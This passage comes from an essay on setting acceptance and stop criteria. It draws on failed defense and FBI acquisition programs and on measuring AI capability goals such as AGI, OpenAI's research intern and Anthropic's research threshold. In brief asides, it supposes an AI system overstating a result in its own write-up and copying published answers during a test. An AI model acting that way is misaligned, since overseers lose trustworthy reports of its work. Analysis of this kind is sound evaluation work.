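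In April 2009, shortly before the review was due, Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed ending the vehicle program. The Pentagon cancelled FCS in June, after six years and about $18 billion. Gates was concerned that the designs relied on information instead of armor and did not reflect the close-quarters fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. This was a validation problem, because a vehicle could have met every requirement and still been wrong for those wars. In Zave and Jackson's formula, the fault was in K, the assumptions about the world.

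Some of the equipment that the Army kept had a similar problem. Sullivan (2011) told Congress in *Defense Acquisitions* that most of the first batch, which included radios, sensors and a small robot, showed little or no military utility in tests, even though the systems had met many of their requirements. Between March and December 2010, the Army paid contractors more than $912 million to develop a second batch, which it then decided not to pursue. A stop criterion should therefore specify which work stops, because much of the work can continue under another name.

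### The Virtual Case File and Sentinel

In 2001, FBI agents kept their cases in paper files and an obsolete computer system. The bureau's Trilogy program was supposed to replace its computers and networks, and a Trilogy contract signed that June called for a web interface to the old case software. After September 11, the FBI decided it needed an entirely new case management system, the Virtual Case File, instead of a web interface. It wanted the first version by December 2003, six months before the original completion date.

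FBI staff and contractors met from January to June 2002 to work out what the system should do, but the Trilogy program still had no firm design baseline. One project manager estimated that its scope grew by about 80%. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's audit report, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005), begins its list of the causes of Trilogy's problems with poorly defined and slowly evolving requirements.

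Because the FBI wanted to sign quickly and could not specify what it was buying, it agreed to reimburse the contractor's costs and pay an award fee on top. The contract had no required completion milestones, no points at which the FBI would review whether to continue, and no penalties for delay.

The contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, delivered the first version on time. The FBI refused it because it was not functional and did not meet the bureau's requirements. The acceptance decision worked, but it came two and a half years into the project. By March 2004 the contractor had fixed the 17 problems that FBI staff raised, but security and records management still needed a lot of work. In January 2005, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005), an FBI official said that the contractor had completed only one-tenth of the planned capability. A month later,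 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General noted, the project still had no final requirements.

The FBI ended the project in March 2005, 15 months after refusing the delivery. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Pre-Acquisition Planning* (2006) put the cost at $170 million, compared with an original budget of about $119 million. Agents kept using paper files and the old system.

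The bureau immediately announced a successor, Sentinel, with the same purpose. It planned to build the new system in phases and spend up to $500 million, according to RCPmag's *FBI Computer Project May Hit $500 Million* (2006). The Inspector General had advised it to freeze the critical design requirements before signing another contract. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's later *Sentinel Audit II* (2006) reported that the FBI had taken important steps to correct its planning mistakes. Sentinel still ran late. In 2010, the FBI took over the work from its main contractor and began building the system in short cycles, each ending with working software that staff could try. The whole bureau was using it by 2012.

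This is the closest the three cases come to a controlled comparison, because the customer and the purpose stayed the same. It is still imperfect, since Sentinel had a much larger budget and the FBI had learned a good deal from the failed project about what its agents needed. The way the FBI finished Sentinel also qualifies the Inspector General's advice, because a team working in short cycles needs settled criteria for the part it is building now but can leave later parts open.

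### The Constellation frigate

The Navy began its frigate program in 2017 with a plan to avoid this kind of trouble by adapting an existing Italian warship and equipping it mostly with systems that other Navy ships already carried. GAO thought the Navy "had good reason to be optimistic" at that stage, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Botched Design Oversight of $22 Billion Frigate, GAO Report Finds*. The shipbuilder Fincantieri Marinette Marine won the contract in April 2020 and was due to deliver the first ship in April 2026.

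The Navy left the design unsettled. It underestimated how much work it would take to apply its own rules, on matters such as surviving damage, to a foreign ship. The changes filled 511 design documents. The builder could not complete the 3D model of the ship, which it needed to write instructions for its workers, until the Navy approved these documents. Leading commercial shipbuilders finish the functional design, which covers the structure and the routes of pipes, cables and ventilation, before construction starts.

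The Navy already had an acceptance criterion for this risk. Before construction, the Secretary of the Navy had to certify to Congress that the basic and functional design was complete, and did so in August 2022. GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) accepted that the Navy's approach satisfied the law but found the design incomplete by the standards of commercial shipyards.

The disagreement arose from how the Navy measured progress. It credited a document as 50% to 75% complete as soon as the builder submitted it, whatever its quality. Some documents had no design content, which Navy engineers attributed to the builder's wish to meet a contract deadline, but these still counted as 50% complete. A builder could therefore get credit for half the design by submitting 511 blank documents. Program officials said they wanted more information than a count of approved documents would give them. That is a reasonable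 aim, but they could have met it by basing partial credit on what reviewers found in each document.

In August 2023, the Constellation-class frigate program reported that its functional design was 92% complete. By February 2024, the Navy had approved 168 of the 511 documents, or 33%. The program later concluded that its real progress was significantly below 92%, according to WorkBoat's *GAO says Constellation class frigates still late and gaining weight*.

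By September 2023, the builder had completed 3.6% of the first ship, compared with the 35.5% scheduled. In October 2023, the ship's estimated weight was more than 10% above the June 2020 figure. A year later the growth had reached 759 metric tons, or nearly 13%, according to TWZ's *Troubled Constellation Frigate Is Now At Least 759 Metric Tons Overweight*. The Navy considered lowering the speed requirement to suit the ship. It expected delivery in 2029, three years late.

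The Navy kept ordering frigates anyway, buying two more for just over $1.04 billion in the week before GAO published its findings in May 2024, as TWZ's *Navy's New Constellation Class Frigate Is A Mess* reported.

In November 2025, Navy Secretary John Phelan cancelled the four ships that the builder had not started. *Navy announces 'strategic shift' away from Constellation frigate* (Wilson, 2025) reported that the other two would continue "under review". Phelan said he cancelled the ships because the Navy needed to grow its fleet faster, and gCaptain quoted the formal ground as "the Navy's convenience". Eight years after the program began, the Navy had no frigate. *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Navy was again looking for foreign designs that were ready for production, and that Fincantieri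 wanted to compete.

### What three failures can prove

These programs are well known because they went wrong, which limits what we can infer from them. Suppose 80% of large government programs begin with unsettled requirements, and this doesn't affect how they turn out. Three failures picked at random would still all have begun with unsettled requirements about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). To measure the effect, we would also need to know how often programs fail when their requirements are settled from the start.

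The frigate fits a pattern. GAO found that for 20 years the Navy's way of buying ships had repeatedly led to higher costs, late deliveries and disappointing performance. But if nearly every naval ship is late, lateness cannot distinguish programs that started well from those that started badly. Commercial shipbuilders are a more useful comparison because they complete their designs before construction, although GAO acknowledges that they also work under different incentives.

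Hindsight is a smaller problem for FCS than for the others. Francis described the missing requirements four years before the cancellation and predicted that problems would emerge late in development, when they are expensive to fix. The frigate audit came before the frigate's cancellation but well after construction had begun. The main audit of the Virtual Case File appeared a month before the FBI gave up and more than a year after the failed delivery, when it was easy to see what had gone wrong. RAND's study came last and drew on interviews with people who already knew the outcome.

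The programs also had other problems that could have sunk them:

| | Future Combat Systems | Virtual Case File | Constellation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Immature at the start | Custom software of a familiar kind | Mostly proven, but with untested propulsion and control systems |
| Contract | At first, a flexible agreement outside the usual federal rules | Costs reimbursed, plus an award | Fixed price, with shared overruns up to a ceiling |
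| Money | Early budget cuts | An extra $78 million to speed up Trilogy | Overruns beyond the ceiling fall mainly on the builder |
| Outside events | Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | The September 11 attacks | Inflation in materials and labor |

Immature technology probably explains much of what happened to FCS. It explains much less about the Virtual Case File, where the Inspector General also blamed weak oversight and management turnover. The FBI had 15 key managers on Trilogy in about three years.

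The three programs used three different forms of contract, so the form of contract is a weaker explanation for their outcomes than it first appears. The choice of contract also depended partly on how settled the requirements were. The FBI chose a loose contract because it couldn't specify what it wanted, and RAND found that the Army could not realistically tie fees to product performance while the performance requirements were still changing. The frigate's stricter contract limited what the Navy had to pay but did not produce a finished design.

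A shortage of money doesn't explain the FBI case well either. Trilogy received $78 million to speed up delivery, but its computers and networks still arrived only slightly before the original date.

Settling every requirement at the outset would not have saved these programs. If the FBI had frozen its requirements in the summer of 2001, it would have received a web interface for an obsolete system. The most rigid requirement in FCS, that vehicles fit into a C-130, did as much harm as the vague ones. The cases support the narrower claim that leaders committed to an expensive next step without the evidence to justify it. The Army did this at Milestone B, and the Navy did it when it began construction. The FBI signed a contract with no later point at which it had to reconsider.

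None of the programs ended because a result met a stop criterion set in advance, either. Gates and Phelan ended programs based on their own judgments about what the military needed, and the FBI gave up after trying for more than a year to rescue software it had already rejected.

### What carries over to AI programs

Army officials raised expectations in Congress and among the public, including a goal of deploying forces within 96 hours, and RAND found that this made it hard for them to relax requirements later. OpenAI has similarly announced a date, March 2028, for an automated AI researcher, but nobody has defined that goal in testable terms. The pressure may therefore work differently. The Army's goal was a definite number, so people would notice if it was relaxed, while a company with a vague goal can meet it by deciding that whatever system it has by the deadline counts as a researcher.

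AI developers could also repeat the Navy's mistake in measuring progress. A company's count of the research tasks its agents complete means little unless readers know whether anyone checked the results. The agents in the JD.com tests scored well on individual tasks but often failed to produce an acceptable application. The frigate program had a similar gap between work submitted and work approved, and the Navy took the higher figure, for work submitted, as a sign that it was ready to build.

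A third parallel is that the builder gets to define the key term in a written criterion. The Navy decided what made a design "complete", just as OpenAI decides when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. This can go wrong even when the builder acts in good faith, because people under pressure to proceed tend to find a generous reading persuasive.

Other features of the three cases do not apply to an AI developer that builds for its own use. Each program had a government customer separate from the contractor, and the FBI could refuse the software because a contractor had written it. The law required GAO to review FCS every year, and GAO could examine internal documents. The AI developer has no such customer, and outsiders learn about its progress largely from what it publishes. It is therefore more important for the company to write down its criteria, but also harder for outsiders to tell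 whether it has followed them.

If a frigate's designers move a pipe after workers have welded the hull around it, the workers have to cut the hull open. An AI developer can retrain a model or restrict what it does, so changing requirements late may cost much less, at least until the developer has published the weights.

A shipyard needs drawings to build a ship, but a developer can train a capable model without specifying what it should be able to do. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its goal of building an AI research intern on schedule, although it had left much of that goal undefined. The history of FCS therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI program with vague goals will produce nothing.

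AI programs also differ from these three because their success can be dangerous. The Army, the FBI and the Navy lost money and years, and went without equipment, because they lacked criteria. The Army would have been glad to have FCS if it had worked. All three programs delivered too little, so they offer hardly any guidance on the dangers of success.

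## What changing requirements costs, and how change is controlled

Requirements or designs kept changing in all three of these programs, but three failures cannot show how much such changes usually cost. Auditors and researchers have studied this in larger samples of weapon programs and software projects. Programs that change their requirements overrun more, but it is hard to tell how much of the overrun the changes cause.

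### Weapon programs

In 2008, GAO surveyed 46 American weapon programs and found that 63% had changed their requirements since development began. Development costs had risen over the first estimates by an average of 72% in the programs that changed requirements and 11% in those that didn't.

GAO left the C-130J transport plane out of the first average because its costs had grown so much. Including it roughly triples the average, to 210%, so the average is a poor guide to the typical program. If these are simple averages, and about 29 programs had changed their requirements, the C-130J's development must have cost about forty times its first estimate.

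RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth*, from the same year, divides the cost growth of 35 mature programs by cause. Government decisions accounted for more than two-thirds of it. The largest were changes in the number of units (22%), growth in requirements (13%) and changes in schedule (9%). Errors in estimating costs came to 10%. New requirements explain only a minority of the growth, whether these figures are shares of it or percentage points added to the original estimates.

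According to Cancian's *Cost Growth* (2010), the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, attributed only about a third of cost growth to decisions. IDA left out changes in quantity, RAND's largest item, which explains part of the difference from RAND's result. About half of the growth from decisions paid for capability missing from the original estimate.

Such extra spending can be worthwhile. Cancian gives the example of the six frigates that Congress authorized in 1794, including the first *Constellation*. They had an unconventional design and needed a rare kind of oak, and they ran late and over budget. But they won eight of their eleven combat actions, largely because of the design that had caused the delays and overruns.

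In *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs*, Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021) coded the reasons auditors gave for overruns in GAO's annual reports on 19 programs from 2003 to 2017. Poor handling of requirements was among the most common, along with immature technology, unfinished designs, testing problems and unexpected technical difficulties. Immature technology mattered most early in a program, and testing problems later. But programs that started with more mature technology tended to have larger overruns, the opposite of what the researchers expected, so a reason can evidently be cited often without being a measured cause of overruns.

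### Software and the arithmetic of growth

Most of the figures on how fast software requirements change go back to the consultant Capers Jones, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. His *Estimating Software Costs* (2007) gives a range of 1% to more than 3% a month after the requirements are first defined. His *Preventing Software Failure* puts the average at about 1%, and *Worst Practice* (2013) gives the same figure in almost the same words. PPI's *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (2021) gives a wider range, from under 1% to over 4%. The trade magazine Baseline reported about 2% a month, citing Software Productivity Research, a firm where Jones worked.

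Small monthly rates add up. If a project's scope grows by a fraction *r* each month, its size after *n* months is:

Sₙ = S₀ × (1 + r)ⁿ

S₀ is the size at the baseline. At 2% growth a month for 24 months, the multiplier is 1.02²⁴, or about 1.61, so a project that began with 100 requirements ends with about 161.

This formula assumes that new requirements lead to further ones, as when a new way to pay also needs a new way to refund. Baseline's figure is 2% of the *original* list, which adds two requirements a month for a total of 148. Compounding makes a bigger difference at higher rates. PPI's example is an application of 10,000 function points (a measure of software size based on what the software does for its users) that takes 36 months to build. At 4% a month, it would grow to about 41,000 with compounding, but 24,400 without.

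Jones's examples fit compound growth better than simple growth. Jones says that at 1% a month for 36 months, almost a third of the finished product may consist of afterthoughts. Compounding gives 30%, and simple growth gives 26%.

Requirements volatility also differs from the rate of growth, because it counts deletions and alterations as well as additions. Only net additions, meaning additions minus deletions, belong in the formula. Suppose a team changes 2% of its requirements each month, of which 1.2 points are additions, 0.3 are deletions and 0.5 are alterations. Its scope grows by 0.9% a month, or about 24% in two years. The alterations don't make the product larger, but they still cost money.

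The cost of requirements depends on when they are added as well as how many there are. Baseline reported that a new requirement costs roughly ten times as much during coding or testing as in the first three months. If a project started with 100 requirements and added two a month, twelve would arrive in the last six months. At ten times the early price, those twelve would cost as much as 120 early ones, which is more than the original 100.

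*Impact of Software Requirement Volatility Pattern on Project Dynamics* (2011) describes a simulation in which timing also mattered. The same total amount of change led to disproportionately different effort, schedules and numbers of errors, depending on how it was spread over the project. COCOMO, a standard cost-estimating model, had not predicted this.

In *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design*, Aaramaa and Markkula (2026) studied how changing requirements affect the people who design a system's overall structure. At the company they examined, the changes disrupted schedules and led to architectural technical debt, meaning structural shortcuts that make later work harder. Aaramaa and Markkula also note that changing requirements may increase the number of defects found in testing. A case study of one company can show how this damage happens, but not how large it usually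 is.

The best-known statistics on software projects are much less reliable than their fame suggests. According to Eveleens (2009), the Standish Group's 1994 Chaos report classed 16% of projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as failures. The people surveyed blamed much of the trouble on incomplete or changing requirements and too little user input.

*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) identifies four problems with these definitions. Standish judged success only by how well a project matched its estimates of cost, time and features. It also counted errors in only one direction, so a project that cost half its estimate was a success, however bad the estimate. Managers can therefore improve their results by padding their estimates. And because organizations estimate in different ways, with unknown biases, an average across them is meaningless.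 Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the Standish figures did not reflect how those projects had gone.

Standish also reported that troubled projects cost on average 189% of their original estimates. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) reports that Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found this overrun much higher than in other studies of the period and thought the survey probably included too many problem projects. The review also calls the figure a "189% cost overrun", but a project that costs 189% of its estimate has overrun by 89%. It does find that later field studies support the survey's qualitative point that poor requirements are among the leading causes of trouble.

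### Do the changes cause the overruns?

One weakness of GAO's comparison of 72% with 11% is that GAO counted reductions and deferrals as changes, along with additions. A program that dropped a radar feature because it had run out of money would fall into the 72% group, even though the overrun caused the change.

Program age is a further problem, because older programs have had more time both to change their requirements and to overspend. Suppose half of all programs are 20 months old and half are 100 months old. Each program's cost rises by 1% of the original estimate every month, whether or not its requirements change, and each program has a 2% chance per month of changing them. About 60% of the programs will then have changed their requirements, which is close to GAO's figure. Their costs will have grown by 78% on average, compared with 33% for the rest. The changes appear to more than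 double cost growth, even though they have no effect on cost in this example.

GAO found in 2010 that the 21% of major programs that were stable and on track were markedly newer than the others and had shorter development cycles. They were also smaller, together accounting for just under 9% of the money.

Official explanations of cost growth may overstate the role of new requirements. *Complexity in an Unexpected Place*, a 2020 article in a defense acquisition journal, reports that program managers have strong incentives to blame all cost growth on new requirements. Saying that the customer asked for more looks better than admitting that the original estimate was wrong. Staff are also often confused about which requirements were in the baseline. RAND and IDA both relied on the Pentagon's official program reports, so these problems could affect their results too.

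The original estimate may have been wrong. *Why System Costs Go Sky High* (2008) quotes RAND's warning that "enormous pressure can be placed on the cost analysts to create optimistic estimates". Cancian suggests calling the later increase "cost discovery". The Pentagon expected the F-22 fighter to cost $24 billion to develop and $96 million per plane. Development cost 50% more than expected and the price per plane doubled, but Cancian argues that nobody could have built a plane with those features for the original price.

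McNicol's *Post-Milestone B Funding Climate and Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2017) comes closest to a natural experiment. Programs can't control when Congress increases the defense budget, so McNicol compared programs that later reached a period of generous funding with those that didn't. Among programs that entered full development when funding was tight, the cost per unit rose by about 5% for each later year of generous funding and by 1.6% for each further year of tight funding.

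The growth may have come from the programs using the money to add capabilities, or to "get well", that is, to admit and pay for what the original capabilities had cost all along. McNicol thinks added capability probably explains a substantial part of the growth but could not separate the two. Separating them would require examining what changed in each program, and more statistics of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

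Late changes almost certainly add cost, because people have to redo finished work. The size of the effect is unknown, and the gap in GAO's figures probably exaggerates it. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers (2010), in *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment*, conclude that the causes of cost growth are too entangled to single one out easily. A manager therefore can't promise that stable requirements will keep a program on budget, but can at least make sure people know the price of a change before they agree to it.

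### How change control works

Change control is the procedure for doing this. It applies to acceptance criteria as well as to requirements. For example, the managers of the imaginary lab from earlier approve the finished criterion for their artificial research engineer in December. This is the baseline, version 1, and from then on nobody may edit it informally.

In July, shortly before the test, the developers want to give the system internet access so that it can look up documentation. They submit a change request that gives the change, the reason for it and the date by which they need an answer.

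Somebody then does an impact analysis to find out what else the change would affect. This is where traceability helps. The lab has kept a record that links each requirement to the need behind it, to the parts of the system that fulfil it and to the tests that check it. By following the links, the analyst finds three consequences:

- The stop clause suspends all runs if the system contacts an address outside the approved list, so the list has to include the documentation sites.
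- The requirement to log every address, which applies only where the system has internet access, comes into force.
- The test uses real requests from January to June. The lab has since published some of the results online, so the system could copy an answer instead of running the experiment.

The developers had not thought of the third consequence, which could have made the test worthless. The analyst adds an estimate of two weeks' extra work and sends the request to the approval board.

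In most organizations, the board includes people who pay for the system, build it and test it. It can approve the request, reject it or defer it to a later version. In this example, it approves access only to a fixed list of documentation sites. The managers issue version 2 of the criterion and keep version 1 on file. The testers repeat every test linked to the change, and a selection of others in case the links are incomplete. When the lab announces a result, it must state which version of the criterion it used, because the task is easier for a system that can look things up.

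*Status Request Changes*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements management software, recommends recording whether each requirement is proposed, approved, implemented, verified or deferred. This helps a team avoid the "ninety percent done" problem, in which a project seems nearly finished for most of its life. The Navy's frigate, whose design was supposedly 92% complete, had a similar problem.

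The flow of change requests can also give early warning of problems. Practical Software and Systems Measurement (2010) lists trends in requirements and the backlog of undecided changes among its leading indicators for engineering projects. A growing backlog may mean that the board is too slow, or that the managers set the baseline before they understood what they wanted.

The Pentagon adopted a version of this procedure late. GAO reported in 2009 that a revised policy had set up review boards to monitor requirements changes, and called this a positive step. It is less clear whether such boards reduce costs. Cancian found surprisingly ambiguous evidence even for well-regarded measures such as building prototypes and waiting for technology to mature.

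Change control also fails if people can reset the baseline whenever it makes a program look bad. Of 43 programs that gave GAO data in 2008, 58% had reset their baselines at least once, and the V-22 aircraft program had done so ten times. Since 1982, the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment had required the Pentagon to tell Congress when a program's cost per unit rose too far above its current baseline. Gansler and colleagues explain that programs could avoid a report by setting a new baseline, which they could do without telling Congress.

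In 2006, Congress added limits on cost growth measured from a program's original baseline. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon reported that costs had grown enough to exceed the limits in 40 of its 85 major programs, and by more than half in 25 of those 40. It didn't have to report these as breaches because the new law let programs adopt their current baseline as the "original" one. The remedy is to keep every version of the baseline and report results against both the first and the latest.

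### The case against freezing requirements

Strict change control makes sense only if the baseline is worth protecting. Jones (1996), in *Strategies for managing requirements creep*, argues that requirements mostly change because people are trying to automate activities they only partly understand. They learn what they need as the work proceeds, so a team that freezes its requirements at the start commits to its least informed version of them.

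PPI describes an expensive example. Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, which threatened to make them fail in 2000. Customers had specifically required the two digits, and managers ignored or rejected engineers' warnings. The requirement was wrong even though it had been stable and easy to test for decades.

The software engineer Barry Boehm proposed a way around this in the 1980s with the spiral model, in which a team repeats a cycle of work. In each cycle, the team sets objectives for the next version, compares ways of achieving them, and identifies the largest risks. It addresses those risks first, often with a prototype. It then builds and checks the version, reviews what it has learned, and decides whether to commit to another cycle. The team needs firm criteria only for the current cycle.

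The Pentagon's equivalent is evolutionary acquisition, in which the military fields a basic system early and improves it in later increments. Gansler and colleagues recommend more flexible requirements for the first increment, so that the last 5–10% of performance doesn't double the cost of each unit. Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015), in *Extreme Cost Growth*, recommend that the Air Force use incremental strategies except where an urgent need clearly outweighs the savings. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* compares six programs that had extreme cost growth with four that had little, and recommends splitting large, complex programs into smaller parts where possible. The six were also much larger and harder than the four, so the comparison cannot show that splitting them would have reduced their cost growth.

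Growth in requirements is easier to manage in short increments. If requirements grow by 2% a month, a team on a six-month increment will have new requests equal to about 13% of its original list by the end. It can leave them for the next increment and finish what it planned. A team on a two-year project has to absorb 61% growth or deliver something out of date. The Pentagon suggests limiting development to about five years, but GAO found that only 11 of 34 programs started since 2001 had planned to meet that limit.

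In exchange, the customer gives up a commitment to the final result. Nobody knows at the outset what the whole system will cost, when it will be finished or what it will do. Every increment can pass while the program drifts from its purpose. The lab could accept a system that repairs old experiments, then one that does so faster, then one that does so at half the price. After two years, every increment would have passed, but the lab would have no evidence that the system can do the work of a research engineer.

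Some decisions also can't wait for a later increment. Cancian points out that most of a weapon's cost is fixed when the military chooses its main capabilities, before it has spent much money. Software is easier to change, but the structure chosen for the first version constrains later ones. This is how the architectural debt described by Aaramaa and Markkula builds up.

Stopping also becomes harder, because the next increment always looks cheap compared with what the organization has already spent, and no single increment has to justify the total. AI developers that revise their safety frameworks between models face a similar difficulty, since each revision may seem small compared with the one before. A program that sets acceptance criteria one increment at a time therefore needs stop criteria that cover all the increments, such as a limit on total spending or an ability that no version may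 gain without a safety review. Managers have to set these before the first increment, when they have invested the least in the system, even though they also know the least about it then.

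## Deciding whether a capability goal has been reached

The imaginary lab wrote its criterion for one job and one queue of requests. Real AI companies have announced larger goals, such as an automated AI researcher or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. People have tried several times to define what would count as reaching such a goal. A simple way to compare their attempts is to ask whether two honest judges with the same evidence would give the same verdict.

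### A goal in a contract

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI, so the two companies needed a definition of AGI. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that they had agreed OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Two judges would probably agree on whether OpenAI had earned $100 billion in profit, because accountants can count it, but they could easily disagree on whether its systems *could* earn that much, which depends on future prices, costs and competitors. Profit is also a poor measure of ability. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one has no rivals and the other is in a price war. If only the first made $100 billion, only it would have AGI by this definition. In NASA's terms, the definition is stronger on verification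 than on validation.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Independence mattered because OpenAI had a reason to declare success early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. But the companies did not announce a test for the panel to apply. One expert might think that AGI must be able to learn a new job over several months, and another that it only has to pass the exams for that job. The panel can settle such a disagreement by voting, which produces the verdict required under the contract, but a second panel could vote the other way without either having made a mistake.

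### Scoring general ability

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, tries to define AGI more precisely by comparing systems with skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. The paper grades breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general. It rates the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging", the lowest level of general AI.

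The group described what a good benchmark would look like but did not build one, so a judge has to choose the tasks. A system that writes code better than 95% of programmers but negotiates worse than most salespeople could rate as Expert on one judge's list and below Competent on another's.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored about 57%. Both scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories.

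Two judges who ran the same tests would get similar totals, but they could still disagree about what a total means, because giving each ability equal weight is a choice. A model with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90%, even though it would be little use on a month-long project, like a colleague who forgot everything overnight. A minimum score for each ability would help, as the imaginary lab's minimum for each type of request did.

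### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern is much narrower than AGI, and OpenAI was the only judge of whether it had succeeded. When OpenAI announced its success in September 2026, it did not state a minimum success rate.

In November, OpenAI published figures that allow a partial check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates count only tasks that agents finished without human help. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

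A sceptical judge would point out that these rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours, while OpenAI's definition of an intern's work includes tasks of a few days. Agents do worse on longer tasks, so their success rate on those is probably below 35%. A more generous judge would reply that an intern works under direction and is allowed some help. In OpenAI's earlier data, people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that agents completed more than 70% of such tasks when people could step in. This calculation is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two sets of figures. OpenAI's definition allows both readings because it has what Gilb would call a scale without a Fail level.

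The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of two kinds of task, one with a success rate of 79% and the other with 25%, the overall rate would be 52%. If they then learned to give agents four of the easier tasks for every harder one, the overall rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

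The scoring adds more uncertainty. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

Anthropic uses a different measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own count, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they would take a person and relied partly on Claude's ratings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages can't be converted into each other, so they don't show which company is closer to an automated researcher.

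### The automated researcher

The March 2028 goal will be harder to judge, because a researcher also decides what is worth trying. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. According to The Rundown AI, staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This kind of help is difficult to measure, because two people who were in the same meeting can honestly disagree about who had the idea.

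Testers could avoid this problem by asking a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it has not seen. They would then measure how much of the human method's gain over the old method the model achieved. For example, if the old method scores 60, the human method scores 70, and the model's method scores 61.5, the model has achieved 15% of the gain.

A criterion for an automated researcher should require someone to reproduce the result, as the imaginary lab's checklist does. Two judges who rerun the model's method should get nearly the same number, but they might disagree if they rely on the model's own write-up, which could overstate the result.

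Such a test would be usable only for a limited time, because once researchers publish the human method, later models may be trained on it. Testers therefore need a supply of discovered but unpublished methods, which the AI companies have and outsiders mostly don't. One method is also a small sample, and a model could fail to find it but discover something equally valuable. Still, a criterion such as "achieves at least 80% of the human gain on 10 of 20 unpublished methods" would give OpenAI a much clearer way to decide whether it has met its 2028 goal than its current definition does.

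### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for a similar ability, but treats it as a warning instead of an achievement. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company can decide that a model has reached the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Crossing the threshold calls for a strong argument that the risks are under control, but no longer for an automatic pause, because Anthropic has dropped that commitment.

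The cost limit in the first condition is easy to check. If the researchers cost $1 billion a year, the AI may cost up to $5 billion. But Anthropic would have to stop the researchers from working to find out for certain whether models could replace all of them. It could try this with one team for a few months, though that team's work would still benefit from other teams' ideas.

To illustrate the second condition, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which the computing power used for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. These gains multiply, so effective computing power grows ninefold (3 × 3). Twice the progress means two normal years of progress in one. The second year's growth multiplies the first's, so effective computing power grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

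If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to provide the rest of the 81, which is a factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. In general, if computing power grows by a factor *c* a year and algorithms normally improve by a factor *a*, doubling the rate of progress requires algorithms to improve by:

a′ = c × a²

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that tripling the rate of discovery takes more than triple the research labor, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then suggests about ten because each new discovery takes more work than the last. Anthropic's staff informally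 estimate about twelve times.

The result is sensitive to Cotra's assumption of equal importance. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take a little under five times the labor. The staff's estimates are also weak support. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that drew on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people have difficulty judging how much AI speeds them up.

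### Had Anthropic crossed it?

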